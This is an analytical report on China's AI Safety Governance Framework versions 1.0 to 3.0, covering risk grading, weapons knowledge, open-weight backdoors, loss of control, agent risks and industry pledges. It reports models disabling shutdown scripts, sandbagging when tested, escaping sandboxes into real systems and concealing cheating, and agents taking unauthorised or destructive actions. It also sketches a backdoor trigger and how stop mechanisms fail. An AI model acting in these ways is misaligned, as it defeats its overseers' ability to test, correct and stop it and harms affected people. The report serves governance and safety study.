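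Many other pairings of risks and measures are less helpful. For the risk that nobody can trace why a model gave a wrong answer, the framework recommends continuing to improve explainability and doing more research on it, which restates the problem as a goal. Bias, poor robustness, model theft and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) all have the same technical measure, a set of secure development standards. All thirteen application risks share the same five governance measures, so the governance advice for terrorism is the same as for personalised news feeds.

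Some measures hardly fit the risks they are paired with. TC260 warned that AI could restructure whole industries and upset traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The table pairs this risk with two technical measures, neither of which would help people who lose work to AI: preventing discrimination in data and outputs, and emergency controls for AI in key sectors.

### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

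According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 of the framework introduced a third category, "derivative" risks, for the effects of large-scale AI use on society and the environment.

A chatbot that helps pupils with their homework could pose all three kinds of risk. If it invents the date of a battle, the fault lies in the model, so the risk is inherent. If a pupil uses it to forge a letter from the headteacher, that is an application risk. If a generation stops learning to write, the risk is derivative, even if the chatbot never makes a mistake and nobody abuses it.

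Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 also included the derivative category, but the 2024 text has only the other two. The mistake is understandable, because TC260 had already put some of the same material under ethical risks. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes version 2.0's passage on employment, childbirth and education, which is almost the same as the 2024 passage.

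In a new statement on jobs, the Safety Governance Framework says that as capital, technology and data gain importance in the economy, the value of labour weakens and demand for "traditional labor" falls markedly. It also warns that disorderly construction of computing centres uses up electricity, land and water, and that people may become emotionally dependent on humanlike products. Sheehan and Singer found a further concern, that reliance on AI could erode people's ability to learn, do research and create independently.

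Version 2.0 also reorganized the practical advice into guidelines for each stage of a system's life, which are research and development, deployment, operation and use. In 2024, TC260 had written separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. A hospital that adapts, runs and uses a model no longer has to decide which of these groups it belongs to.

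Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in these guidelines. It overstates the difference between the two versions when it calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". One of its examples of the new detail is that developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, which TC260 had already requested in 2024.

In version 3.0, TC260 kept the three categories but gave agents, embodied AI and effects on cybersecurity their own headings under application risks. Embodied AI is AI in a robot, vehicle or other machine that acts physically. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained the change by saying that the internet used to carry behaviour and information from the physical world into a virtual one, but what agents do in the virtual world can now affect the physical one.

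TC260 lists four risks of embodied AI. A machine may misperceive its surroundings if someone interferes with its sensors or the light suddenly changes. A hallucination or control fault may make it move in a way that injures people, for instance during surgery. A care robot may make people emotionally dependent or cross their physical boundaries, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an accident. In a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, one faulty machine may set off a chain of failures.

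On cybersecurity, version 1.0 mostly described attackers who use AI to find flaws, crack passwords and write malicious code. Version 3.0 also covers defenders. TC260 warns that protection based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt, and that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. It also lists agents that start attacks on their own, a risk better classed under loss of control.

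The new headings make the classification more topical but less orderly, because they mix types of product (embodied AI), harm (cyberattacks) and fault (hallucinations). If a hacker uses AI to take over a delivery robot and the robot hits a cyclist, the accident fits under several headings. This overlap is manageable for an engineer using the headings as a checklist. It would be more of a problem for anyone compiling accident statistics, because two agencies could file the same accident under different headings.

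| Part of the framework | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | 13 risks from models and algorithms, data, and systems | Kept, with more detail | 17 risks; models and algorithms now separate; flaws in synthetic data included |
| Application risks | 13 risks: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive, ethical | Kept, with a fuller account of weapons knowledge | Separate headings for agents, embodied AI and effects on cybersecurity |
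| Derivative risks | No such category; some of the material under ethical risks | Added, including jobs, resources and emotional dependence | Kept |
| Open-weight models | Only flaws that pass on when companies reuse a model | Spreading defects and "malicious models" | Removable safeguards and copies that nobody can repair centrally |
| Grading | Recommended, without levels | Three factors and five levels | Same three factors; an appendix on grading |
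| Practical guidelines | By audience | By stage of the system's life | By stage of the system's life |
| Governance measures | Ten | More detail, including shared risk databases | Five groups, one of them on regulatory sandboxes |

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product under supervision, with room to make mistakes and correct them.

### Grading by use, intelligence and scale

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 recommended grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacity exceeded a threshold. It did not define the grades or specify the threshold.

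Version 2.0 provides three factors for risk grading: the application scenario (what people use the system for), its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists five levels:

1. Low risk
2. Moderate risk
3. Considerable risk
4. Major risk
5. Extremely serious risk

TC260 kept the three factors in version 3.0, where the grade is supposed to determine the measures. Wen's reason, given in China Daily, is that protection should match the level of the specific risk and that there is no fixed balance point between safety and innovation.

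Two invented examples show how the factors work. Their risk levels are unofficial judgements and assume that "level of intelligence" includes how far a system can act without human involvement.

| System | Application scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that answers questions for one online shop | Shopping; mistakes are an annoyance | Can only write replies | A few hundred customers a day | Low |
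| The same bot across a retail platform, with power to issue refunds | Shopping and payments | Can act on accounts | Millions of customers | Moderate or considerable |
| Program that proposes how to distribute power on a university campus | Electricity | Proposes; an engineer decides | One campus | Moderate or considerable |
| Program that dispatches electricity for a province | Critical infrastructure | Acts without waiting for approval | Tens of millions of people | Major or extremely serious |

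The small shop's bot is low on every factor. The worst likely result is that a customer returns a pair of shoes a day too late. When a platform adopts the bot for 100,000 shops and lets it issue refunds, the setting is still retail, but a phrase that tricks the bot into issuing a refund will work in every shop.

The dispatch program decides how much each power station generates, so that supply matches demand from minute to minute. This use alone raises its risk grade. In version 1.0, TC260 listed energy among the sectors where AI errors threaten personal safety and economic stability. If a failure could cut power to hospitals and waterworks across a province, "extremely serious" is the natural grade.

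Under TC260's 2024 guidelines, the provider of an ordinary service such as the shop's bot should mainly explain what the product can and cannot do and keep it within its intended scope. Operators in key sectors should carry out risk assessments and regular audits, require human authorisation, and be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods. They should also record each time staff reject an AI decision and analyse the disagreement. To switch to manual control, a grid operator would need dispatchers who can still balance the grid by hand, which takes practice.

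A system is harder to grade when the three factors point to different grades. For example, a simple, decades-old program can run a whole power grid, while a very capable model can be used to write birthday cards. Averaging the factors would give the old program a middling grade, although its failure would be a disaster. It would make more sense to base the grade on the worst plausible consequence. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme in version 2.0 as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and report that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. An energy regulator would therefore have to decide how to grade the grid program. TC260 is also writing a standard with more detailed steps, and published a draft for comment in July 2026 (Mok, 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*).

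None of the three factors measures how well a system is protected. In CAICT's method, a hospital repeats its test after fixing a fault, and the remaining risk goes down. But when the dispatch program's operator improves its defences against hackers, the program's use, intelligence and scale stay the same, and so does its TC260 grade. The grade is better understood as a measure of how much protection a system needs, and someone still has to check that the protection exists and works. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, of a cyberspace research academy that helped draft version 3.0, as saying that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks.

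Chinese researchers have proposed other ways of grading. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, call the existing schemes for language models fragmented. They had AI and human experts analyse real security incidents together, and rated the risks as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a method software engineers use to score threats by factors such as damage and the number of people affected. Using real incidents makes the grades easier to justify, but the method is less suited to risks that have not yet caused an incident, including some of the worst ones that TC260 lists.

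### Help with weapons

TC260 has warned since version 1.0 that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The 2024 text contains three technical measures that address this:

- Developers should exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training.
- Providers should limit a service to what its users actually need, and remove functions that people might abuse.
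- Providers should become better at tracing what customers finally use a system for.

The table in version 1.0 pairs the weapons risk only with the limits on services and the tracing of use. It lists data exclusion under data risks, so a reader looking up weapons would miss it.

Version 2.0 renamed the risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons, meaning loss of control over the knowledge rather than the AI. It also explained how this might happen. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents to help them answer. Extremists could use both to acquire know-how. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge,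 which has both peaceful and military uses.

The Safety Governance Framework nevertheless keeps the exclusion of sensitive training data as a countermeasure. Its own description of the risk shows why this measure is weak, since a system that can look up documents can retrieve what the developer removed from the training data.

A model may also provide dangerous knowledge without having seen any sensitive document. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies, described an example in a March 2026 report about a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI ran with academic experts. The model had no access to secret data, and nobody asked it to invent a weapon. Without safeguards, it still helped non-specialists understand complex chemical processes faster than a conventional search did. The centre concluded that the risk lies in a model's ability to combine scattered public information and put it in context.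 GPT-4 could not carry out or verify a synthesis, so it could only help with planning, but it dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable.

There is still a good case for narrower exclusion. A developer can remove detailed laboratory instructions and keep textbook chemistry, which leaves an amateur with more work to do. Exclusion also helps once a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can extract knowledge that the model never learned, although a determined user could add it through further training. Stricter filters remove more legitimate knowledge, however, and one that removed everything useful to a poisoner would remove much of toxicology, which doctors need.

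Service limits and usage tracing work best when a company runs the model on its own computers, because it can then refuse a request, notice a suspicious series of questions and close the account. The company cannot do these things when a copy of the model runs on someone else's machine.

Version 1.0 also does not specify a test of weapons knowledge or a result that should stop a release, though TC260 asked developers to evaluate their models regularly. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, so it evidently does not regard the matter as settled.

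### Defects and misuse of open-weight models

The weapons problem overlaps with the problem of open-weight models. Tsinghua CISS also discusses a December 2025 RAND report, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, for which researchers questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

In version 1.0, TC260 treated open-source technology mainly as a way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and came closest to warning about it in an entry on the reuse of models. Companies often build a product by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training a general model further on their own data, and any security flaw in the original may pass to the product. The table lists two measures against this risk, protecting a running model from tampering and controlling the release of personal and other important data. Neither would find a flaw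 already present in the original model. The guidelines for service providers contain the most useful advice, which is to check developers' statements so that responsibility can be traced back through every model in the chain.

Version 2.0 adds what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative discussion in China of the risks of open-weight models, which the government has generally supported. It warns that defects in a base model may spread and grow as others build on it, and that criminals may find it easier to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it offers is that developers and others should better assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

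Suppose an attacker has hidden a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, so that it approves any request containing a certain odd phrase. A software company fine-tunes the model to check invoices and sells the product to 400 businesses. The backdoor may well survive the fine-tuning, since the phrase never occurs in ordinary invoices. The attacker then sends an invoice containing the phrase and gets paid. Even if the original developer finds the flaw and publishes a repaired model, the software company still has to hear about it, repeat its fine-tuning and replace the product at all 400 businesses.

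To prevent this, an assessment would have to record which base model each product uses, detect hidden behaviour, and provide a way to warn everyone further down the chain. Version 2.0 partly meets these requirements. Geopolitechs mentions vulnerability checks on third-party tools before deployment and shared risk databases, but a check for known vulnerabilities would not catch a backdoor that nobody has reported.

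Assessing how flaws spread does even less against malicious models, because a fraudster who deliberately strips out a model's safeguards will not carry out an assessment. The original developer has the most influence before release, when it can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards and keep the weights private if the results are alarming. Recommending that developers withhold weights would be awkward in China, where companies compete through open models.

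TC260 was more candid in version 3.0, which classes safeguards that can be removed and model copies that can't be repaired as inherent risks. A careful developer can reduce these risks but not eliminate them. Wen reports in China Daily that version 3.0 also calls for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain.

A year after version 2.0 recommended better assessment, the businesses in the invoice example would still have had no routine test to rely on. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

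## Loss of control over AI systems

Besides attacks such as backdoors, TC260 has warned since 2024 about AI that escapes human control with no attacker involved. The Chinese term, 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control"), describes a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The first version of the Safety Governance Framework put this at the end of a list, as a remote possibility, but by the third version TC260 was citing examples.

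### From the last ethical risk to a governing principle

In version 1.0, TC260 listed "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" as the last of its ethical risks, after discrimination and upheaval in the social order. It warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) highlighted this passage two days after version 1.0 came out.

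TC260 did little with the warning at first. Of its technical measures for ethical risks, only emergency controls for AI in key sectors were relevant, and they would be of limited use against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. TC260 used the words "loss of control" in a different entry, on finance, energy and transport, to describe systems that fail after improper use or an outside attack, such as a self-driving car disabled by a hacker.

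In version 2.0, TC260 still treated loss of control as a future risk. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), TC260 did not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control.

The larger change was at the front of the document, where TC260 added a fifth governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It says that AI should always remain under human control, a phrase also used in the Ethical Norms, and that people should strictly prevent risks that could threaten humanity's survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported, though Wang was writing on the CAC's own website and was not an outside observer. Still, the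 principle did change the document's aim, because keeping people in control also protects against harms that are not on any list a company could work through.

Version 2.0 also contained more practical demands. Sheehan and Singer highlight its "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and its requirement that humans keep final authority. In engineering, a circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when something exceeds a set limit. A bank could use one to suspend a trading agent that places more than 500 orders a minute. With one-click control, a person decides whether to halt the agent and can do so with a single command. Humans keep final authority even when nothing has gone wrong, so the bank's staff would decide what the agent may trade and could overrule it.

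In version 3.0, TC260 treats part of the danger as current. Its entry on behaviour that deviates from expectations is listed among the inherent risks of models, next to hallucinations, and does not mention self-awareness. This is an improvement, because a system can be hard to stop without being conscious, and engineers can check whether a model has disabled a shutdown script but have no accepted test for self-awareness.

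TC260 still lists AI escaping human control among the derivative risks, saying it "may even" happen. In the preface, it also says that AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can foresee and control. The fifth principle now names agents and no longer refers to human survival, but the first principle calls for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development".

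| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | Last ethical risk | Governing principle and future risk | Governing principle, present model risk and future risk |
| Evidence cited | None; a future possibility | None; a sudden leap "not ruled out" | Reports of models in tests and research |
| Role of self-awareness | One of the warning signs | In the heading of the risk | Absent from the entry on model behaviour |
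| Main response | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, regular tests by developers | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a framework for agents |

The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank gave the subject less weight, acknowledging the risk of losing control of AGI but rating it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That rating is compatible with most of version 3.0. An AGI takeover can be unlikely in the next few years while today's agents regularly exceed their instructions, and the two problems call for different work.

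TC260 was also following a wider trend. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found the term in a California law, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the safety policies of some leading companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published two months before version 3.0, devoted a section to assessing loss-of-control risk.

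### What version 3.0 reports as already observed

A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" covers the models that disabled their shutdown scripts and two other groups. Some models recognised that they were being tested and then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores.

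If a developer plans to restrict any model that proves good at hacking, a model can avoid the restriction by doing badly on the hacking test on purpose. This behaviour is also the most awkward for TC260, which relies on testing throughout the Safety Governance Framework. A model that scores poorly on purpose can look harmless to its testers, whereas a refusal to shut down is visible to the person who gave the order.

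TC260 names no company, model or date for these examples and cites only "industry reports", so any link to a particular incident is an inference.

The entry into outside systems closely resembles an OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which an agent got around its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel found that the agent had broken out of isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to conceal its cheating. The panel published its brief on 21 September, a week after version 3.0 came out, so if TC260 had this incident in mind, it must have relied on earlier accounts.

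虎嗅网's *当AI开始拥有「手」* (2026) describes a second incident that month, summarising a report by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. In 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developer's safety filters to measure what the underlying model could do, so this incident, unlike the first, did not involve an escape.

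The British incident better fits a second box in version 3.0, where TC260 warns about agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 also says that advanced models have repeatedly broken the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. The institute published its report on 4 August, early enough for the drafters to have seen it.

Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, discusses the OpenAI incident and a breach of a test environment by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Courts may soon have to consider such behaviour. According to 郑 (2026), in *加州起诉 OpenAI*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over actions that a model took by itself.

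Testers give models hard targets, powerful tools and sometimes weaker safeguards than customers get, so the British figure of about 8 percent is weak evidence about how an agent that sorts invoices in an office would behave. However, the tests affected real people and organisations that had not agreed to take part.

### What counts as loss of control

In December 2025, Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI, according to Tsinghua CISS. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who wrote the centre's glossary entry, proposed a definition under which control is lost if a system does not run according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

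The first half is too broad. A translation program that confuses a river bank with a savings bank is not doing what people intended, but its user can correct the sentence or close the program. If every such error counted, loss of control would happen constantly and the term would be useless as a warning. The second half is closer to the distinctive problem, that the usual remedies no longer work.

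| Situation | Example | Who can still stop the system? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | An agent misreads a calendar and books the wrong day | Its user | Correct the booking and repair the fault |
| Misuse by people | A fraudster has an agent write to thousands of pensioners | The fraudster | Close the account and call the police |
| Loss of state supervision | A student runs an unregistered model at home | The student | Registration or inspection, if the state considers it necessary |
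| Loss of control | An agent keeps running after its operators have ordered it to stop | Nobody, or only someone outside with another means of cutting it off | Cut off its network access, credentials or power |

A malfunction becomes a loss of control if the fault also blocks the stop command. A hijacked agent is harder to classify because control has passed from its owner to the hijacker. The owner may experience this much like other losses of control, but the remedy is to lock out the hijacker, which retraining the model would not do.

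Chinese usage blurs some of these distinctions. TC260 uses the same word, 失控 ("loss of control"), when it discusses loss of control over weapons knowledge, though that risk is really misuse by people, and perhaps a failure of state supervision. A drafter who treats it as the same problem as a model that resists shutdown may recommend a stop button, which would not deter terrorists because they would be using the system as they intended.

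An accident at Tsinghua University is a good test of the definition. 李 (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, reports that a student of Professor Xu Ke told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. The agent attempted the task the student wanted but broke the rule about where to do it.

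Under the first half of Li Qiang's definition, whether the agent pursued the intended objective depends on how one describes that objective. It did if the objective was "reproduce the flaw", but not if it was "reproduce the flaw in the sandbox". The definition is therefore not much help to an investigator.

The second half gives a clearer result, because nothing in the report suggests that the agent resisted a command or hid its actions. The student could presumably have stopped it by closing the program. On this account, the student kept control of the agent despite losing the data, so the accident counts as behaviour that deviates from expectations. It would be closer to a loss of control if the agent had disguised the deletion as routine maintenance, since nobody can correct an action they don't know about, and closer still if the agent had blocked a command to stop.

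A user's satisfaction with the result does not show that an AI agent is under control. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a sales report by five o'clock, and the agent finishes on time by using a colleague's password to open a restricted file. The manager is happy, but the company set the restriction, and the manager had no right to lend the colleague's password. The company has lost control if it cannot find out what happened, withdraw the access and enforce the rule next time. "Under human control" must therefore mean control by the people entitled to set the limits, who are often not the people giving the instructions.

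This narrower definition leaves out smaller violations, which a safety body has good reason to record because a warning comes too late once nobody can stop a system. TC260's separate entry on unexpected behaviour covers them without stretching the term "loss of control". A hospital, for example, could log every case in which an agent exceeded its instructions and, if the number rises, restrict the agent while it still obeys.

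Li Qiang also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" over a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By analogy, the student had overall control of the agent but not effective control over the deletion. This describes the accident well, but it would be a poor rule for liability, because a company could escape blame by giving its agents vague orders. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's public security ministry, told the conference where Xu spoke that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility and that the people or organisations behind it must.

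### Four risks of AI agents

In version 3.0, TC260 divides the risks of agents into identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on Chinese agent policy, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight to Shanghai for up to 5,000 yuan. The agent has to read the user's calendar, confirm their identity, compare prices, place an order, pay, and perhaps change the ticket later.

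| Risk | What TC260 warns about | How it could affect the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive authority | The agent has access to the whole bank account when it needs only 5,000 yuan |
| Reasoning and planning | Misunderstood intentions, departures from the plan, hijacked goals | It buys a ticket for 4,900 yuan that arrives after the meeting |
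| Use of tools | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated replies, overload | A fake booking service returns false prices and collects the payment |
| Memory | Improper storage, distortion, contamination, theft | It remembers an old passport number, or an attacker plants a false preference for one airline |

Most of these risks are familiar security problems, such as misuse of an agent through stolen credentials or bad data in the form of a false price in a database. The second risk, in which an agent departs from its instructions without outside interference, comes closest to loss of control in the strict sense. But the other three determine how much damage such an agent can do. For example, if it holds a card with a limit of 5,000 yuan that expires tonight, a bad plan costs at most 5,000 yuan.

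Permissions are harder to manage when agents delegate tasks. The booking agent might pass the price comparison to a second agent, which calls a third. 虎嗅网 describes a rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it received, and that permissions expire when the task is done. Under this rule, the price-comparison agent could not pay for anything, even if it misunderstood its job.

Planning is harder to constrain, partly because people instruct agents in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, told the same conference that this ambiguity makes it difficult to define the limits of control. For example, a human assistant who knows the traveller will understand "book something sensible", but an agent may choose a flight with two changes at night because it is cheap. Wei was less worried about malice than about gullibility, and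 described agents as clever but childish and very easy to mislead.

TC260 also included an appendix with a risk management framework for agents, which takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. According to 虎嗅网, version 3.0 covers an agent's design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and retirement. Companies can easily forget retirement. For example, if a firm stops using a booking agent but doesn't cancel its payment credentials, it leaves an unmonitored account that can still spend money.

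Working through the stages also helps to locate a failure. In the Tsinghua accident, an investigator would ask at the design stage why the agent could reach the student's files, at the instruction stage whether the sandbox rule was clear, and at the tool stage whether anything checked the target before a destructive command ran. The design-stage question is the most promising, because an agent without access to the work computer could not have wiped it, however it interpreted the instruction.

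### The principles for trustworthy AI

The next appendix in version 3.0 is much shorter, at two pages, and sets out "fundamental principles for trustworthy AI". It first appeared in version 2.0 as the second appendix, which is now the agent framework.

CAICT treated being reliable and controllable as one of five properties of trustworthy AI that engineers could test. TC260 combines trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control in one governing principle, so a system that people cannot control would fail the main requirement rather than one of several. In version 2.0, the principles were supposed to cover technical safeguards, the alignment of AI with human values, and cooperation in governance.

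According to Tsinghua CISS, version 2.0 also presented the principles as a way to build broad international agreement on the risk of losing control. That helps explain why they are so general, since governments that disagree about censorship or chips can still agree that people should remain in charge. The nine pages on agents contain more instructions for developers.

### Whether a stop mechanism secures control

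Circuit breakers and one-click control are appealing because they don't require anyone to understand a model's inner workings. The argument is that people keep control of a system as long as they can switch it off. For this to hold in an emergency, three things have to be true:

1. Someone, or an automatic monitor, notices the problem in time.
2. The stop mechanism works.
3. The system does not avoid it.

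TC260 calls for technical monitoring and early warning to detect problems. China National Radio describes the aim as being able to find, locate and deal with a problem once it occurs. An automatic circuit breaker is particularly useful because an agent can delete a disk in less time than an employee needs to read an alert. But somebody has to choose in advance the limit that trips it. A limit of 500 orders a minute will miss a single ruinous order, but if the breaker trips at every unusual action, it will interrupt so much ordinary work that staff may turn it off.

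The British incident gives reason for caution about the first premise. The evaluators were specialists studying the agents' behaviour, but the maintainer of the open-source project stopped the most serious attack by refusing to accept the code. The maintainer had no role in the test and no way to shut the agents down. A careful person who receives an agent's work can be a better safeguard than a monitor watching the agent, but nobody should rely on such a person being there.

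The second premise is mostly an engineering problem, and the frameworks offer the most help with it. The stop command has to reach every part of the system, including any agents to which the first agent has delegated work. It also has to cancel their credentials, or a stray process may continue the task. Companies can test this in a drill, but a drill doesn't help with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the original developer can't shut them down.

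虎嗅网 describes a control layer outside the model that checks identity and risk before every use of a tool and waits for a person to confirm high-risk actions. Training a model to respect limits makes violations less likely, but an outside layer can block an action even when the training has failed. With such a layer, the Tsinghua agent could still have selected the wrong computer, but the command would not have run until the student approved it.

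The third premise is the weakest, and TC260 supplies the evidence against it. If some models have altered the scripts meant to shut them down, a developer can't assume that the next one won't. In version 2.0, TC260 sensibly asked developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. But by version 3.0 it was reporting that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model that shuts down every time it is tested may have learned to do so only in tests.

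Moving the switch out of the model's reach solves part of this problem, because a model cannot edit a script on a machine it has no access to, and cutting the power to a server works whatever the model does. But a system can still avoid being stopped if it conceals its actions well enough that no one sees a reason to use the switch. The third premise then fails because the first does. OpenAI's agent has reportedly already tried to conceal its cheating.

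A speaker at the October conference proposed limiting what agents can acquire. Under the proposed "four nos", AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not expand them, and call tools but not widen its own permissions. These rules would make the third premise easier to satisfy, because a system that can't obtain new permissions has fewer ways around a switch. However, they are only prohibitions, and the agents in version 3.0's examples had also broken prohibitions. The last two rules are the easiest to enforce, since a company can fix budgets and permissions in software that the agent doesn't control.

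Even an off switch that always worked would leave two problems. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, as in the case of the student whose computer was emptied. People may also depend on the agent too much to stop it. Grid dispatchers who are out of practice at running the grid manually will hesitate to stop the agent on a winter evening. TC260's older advice to keep a manual method ready may therefore matter as much for human control as the circuit breaker.

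## Company pledges and what companies have done

When no law requires an off switch or a manual fallback, companies decide whether to build one. In such cases, Chinese officials and industry bodies often rely on "self-discipline" (自律, *zilü*), in which companies publicly promise good conduct and risk their reputations if they break that promise.

### How self-discipline works

Typically, an industry alliance drafts the pledges, companies sign them, and the alliance publishes the signatories' names. The main example is the China AI Industry Alliance's (AIIA's) *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which 17 companies signed in December 2024. The signatories accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders", but because they made their commitments to everyone, no specific party can enforce them. AIIA did not provide for inspections, complaints, penalties or the expulsion of companies that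 break their commitments.

A company that breaks a pledge may still lose the goodwill of officials. The industry ministry backs both AIIA and CAICT, which announced the commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that this backing gives the commitments particular weight because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. That is plausible, but Singer gives no example of officials punishing a company over a pledge.

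According to Singer, the Joint Pledge and related recommendations from AIIA's working groups became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, companies have a reason to help draft such documents even when nobody enforces them, because similar wording may later appear in binding rules.

### From the Joint Pledge to the AI Safety Commitments

The Joint Pledge of 2019 was mostly a statement of ethics. The six commitments of 2024 are about what a company does internally:

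1. Appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and manage risks throughout a model's life.
2. Have experts attack each model ("red-teaming") before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data against tampering, and encrypt the data that users supply.
4. Test hardware and software for weaknesses, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries.
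6. Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

An outsider could check most of these commitments more easily than a promise to be fair, for example by finding out whether a company has a safety team. But AIIA dropped its most concrete demand of 2019, that people be able to take over a running system promptly. The 2024 text mentions control only as a research topic, under "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

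Besides Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, Ant, SenseTime, iFlytek, China Mobile and the security company 360. Megvii also signed. Critics of the 2019 principles had cited its surveillance business. English readers can easily miss DeepSeek because the translated list calls it "DeepQuest".

In July 2025, companies renewed the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this round. There is no public sign that DeepSeek suffered for staying away, which is consistent with the pledges being voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

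In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on agent safety, again under AIIA's leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. An agent called OpenClaw then spread so quickly in China that several government agencies issued warnings about it. AIIA responded by running security tests and collecting good practices from the cloud companies that host such agents.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

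Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the Chinese pledge. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired AIIA's, because their wording is similar and sometimes identical.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AI Safety Commitments |
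|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds beyond which severe risks are intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Testing | Red-teaming, with a focus on severe threats | Red-teaming, with attention to industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Organisation | Accountable governance structures | A named leader and a specialised team |
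| Transparency | Report capabilities and limits; publish a safety framework | Report capabilities, limits and safety measures |
| Data | No detailed promise | Protection against tampering, leaks and unauthorised access |
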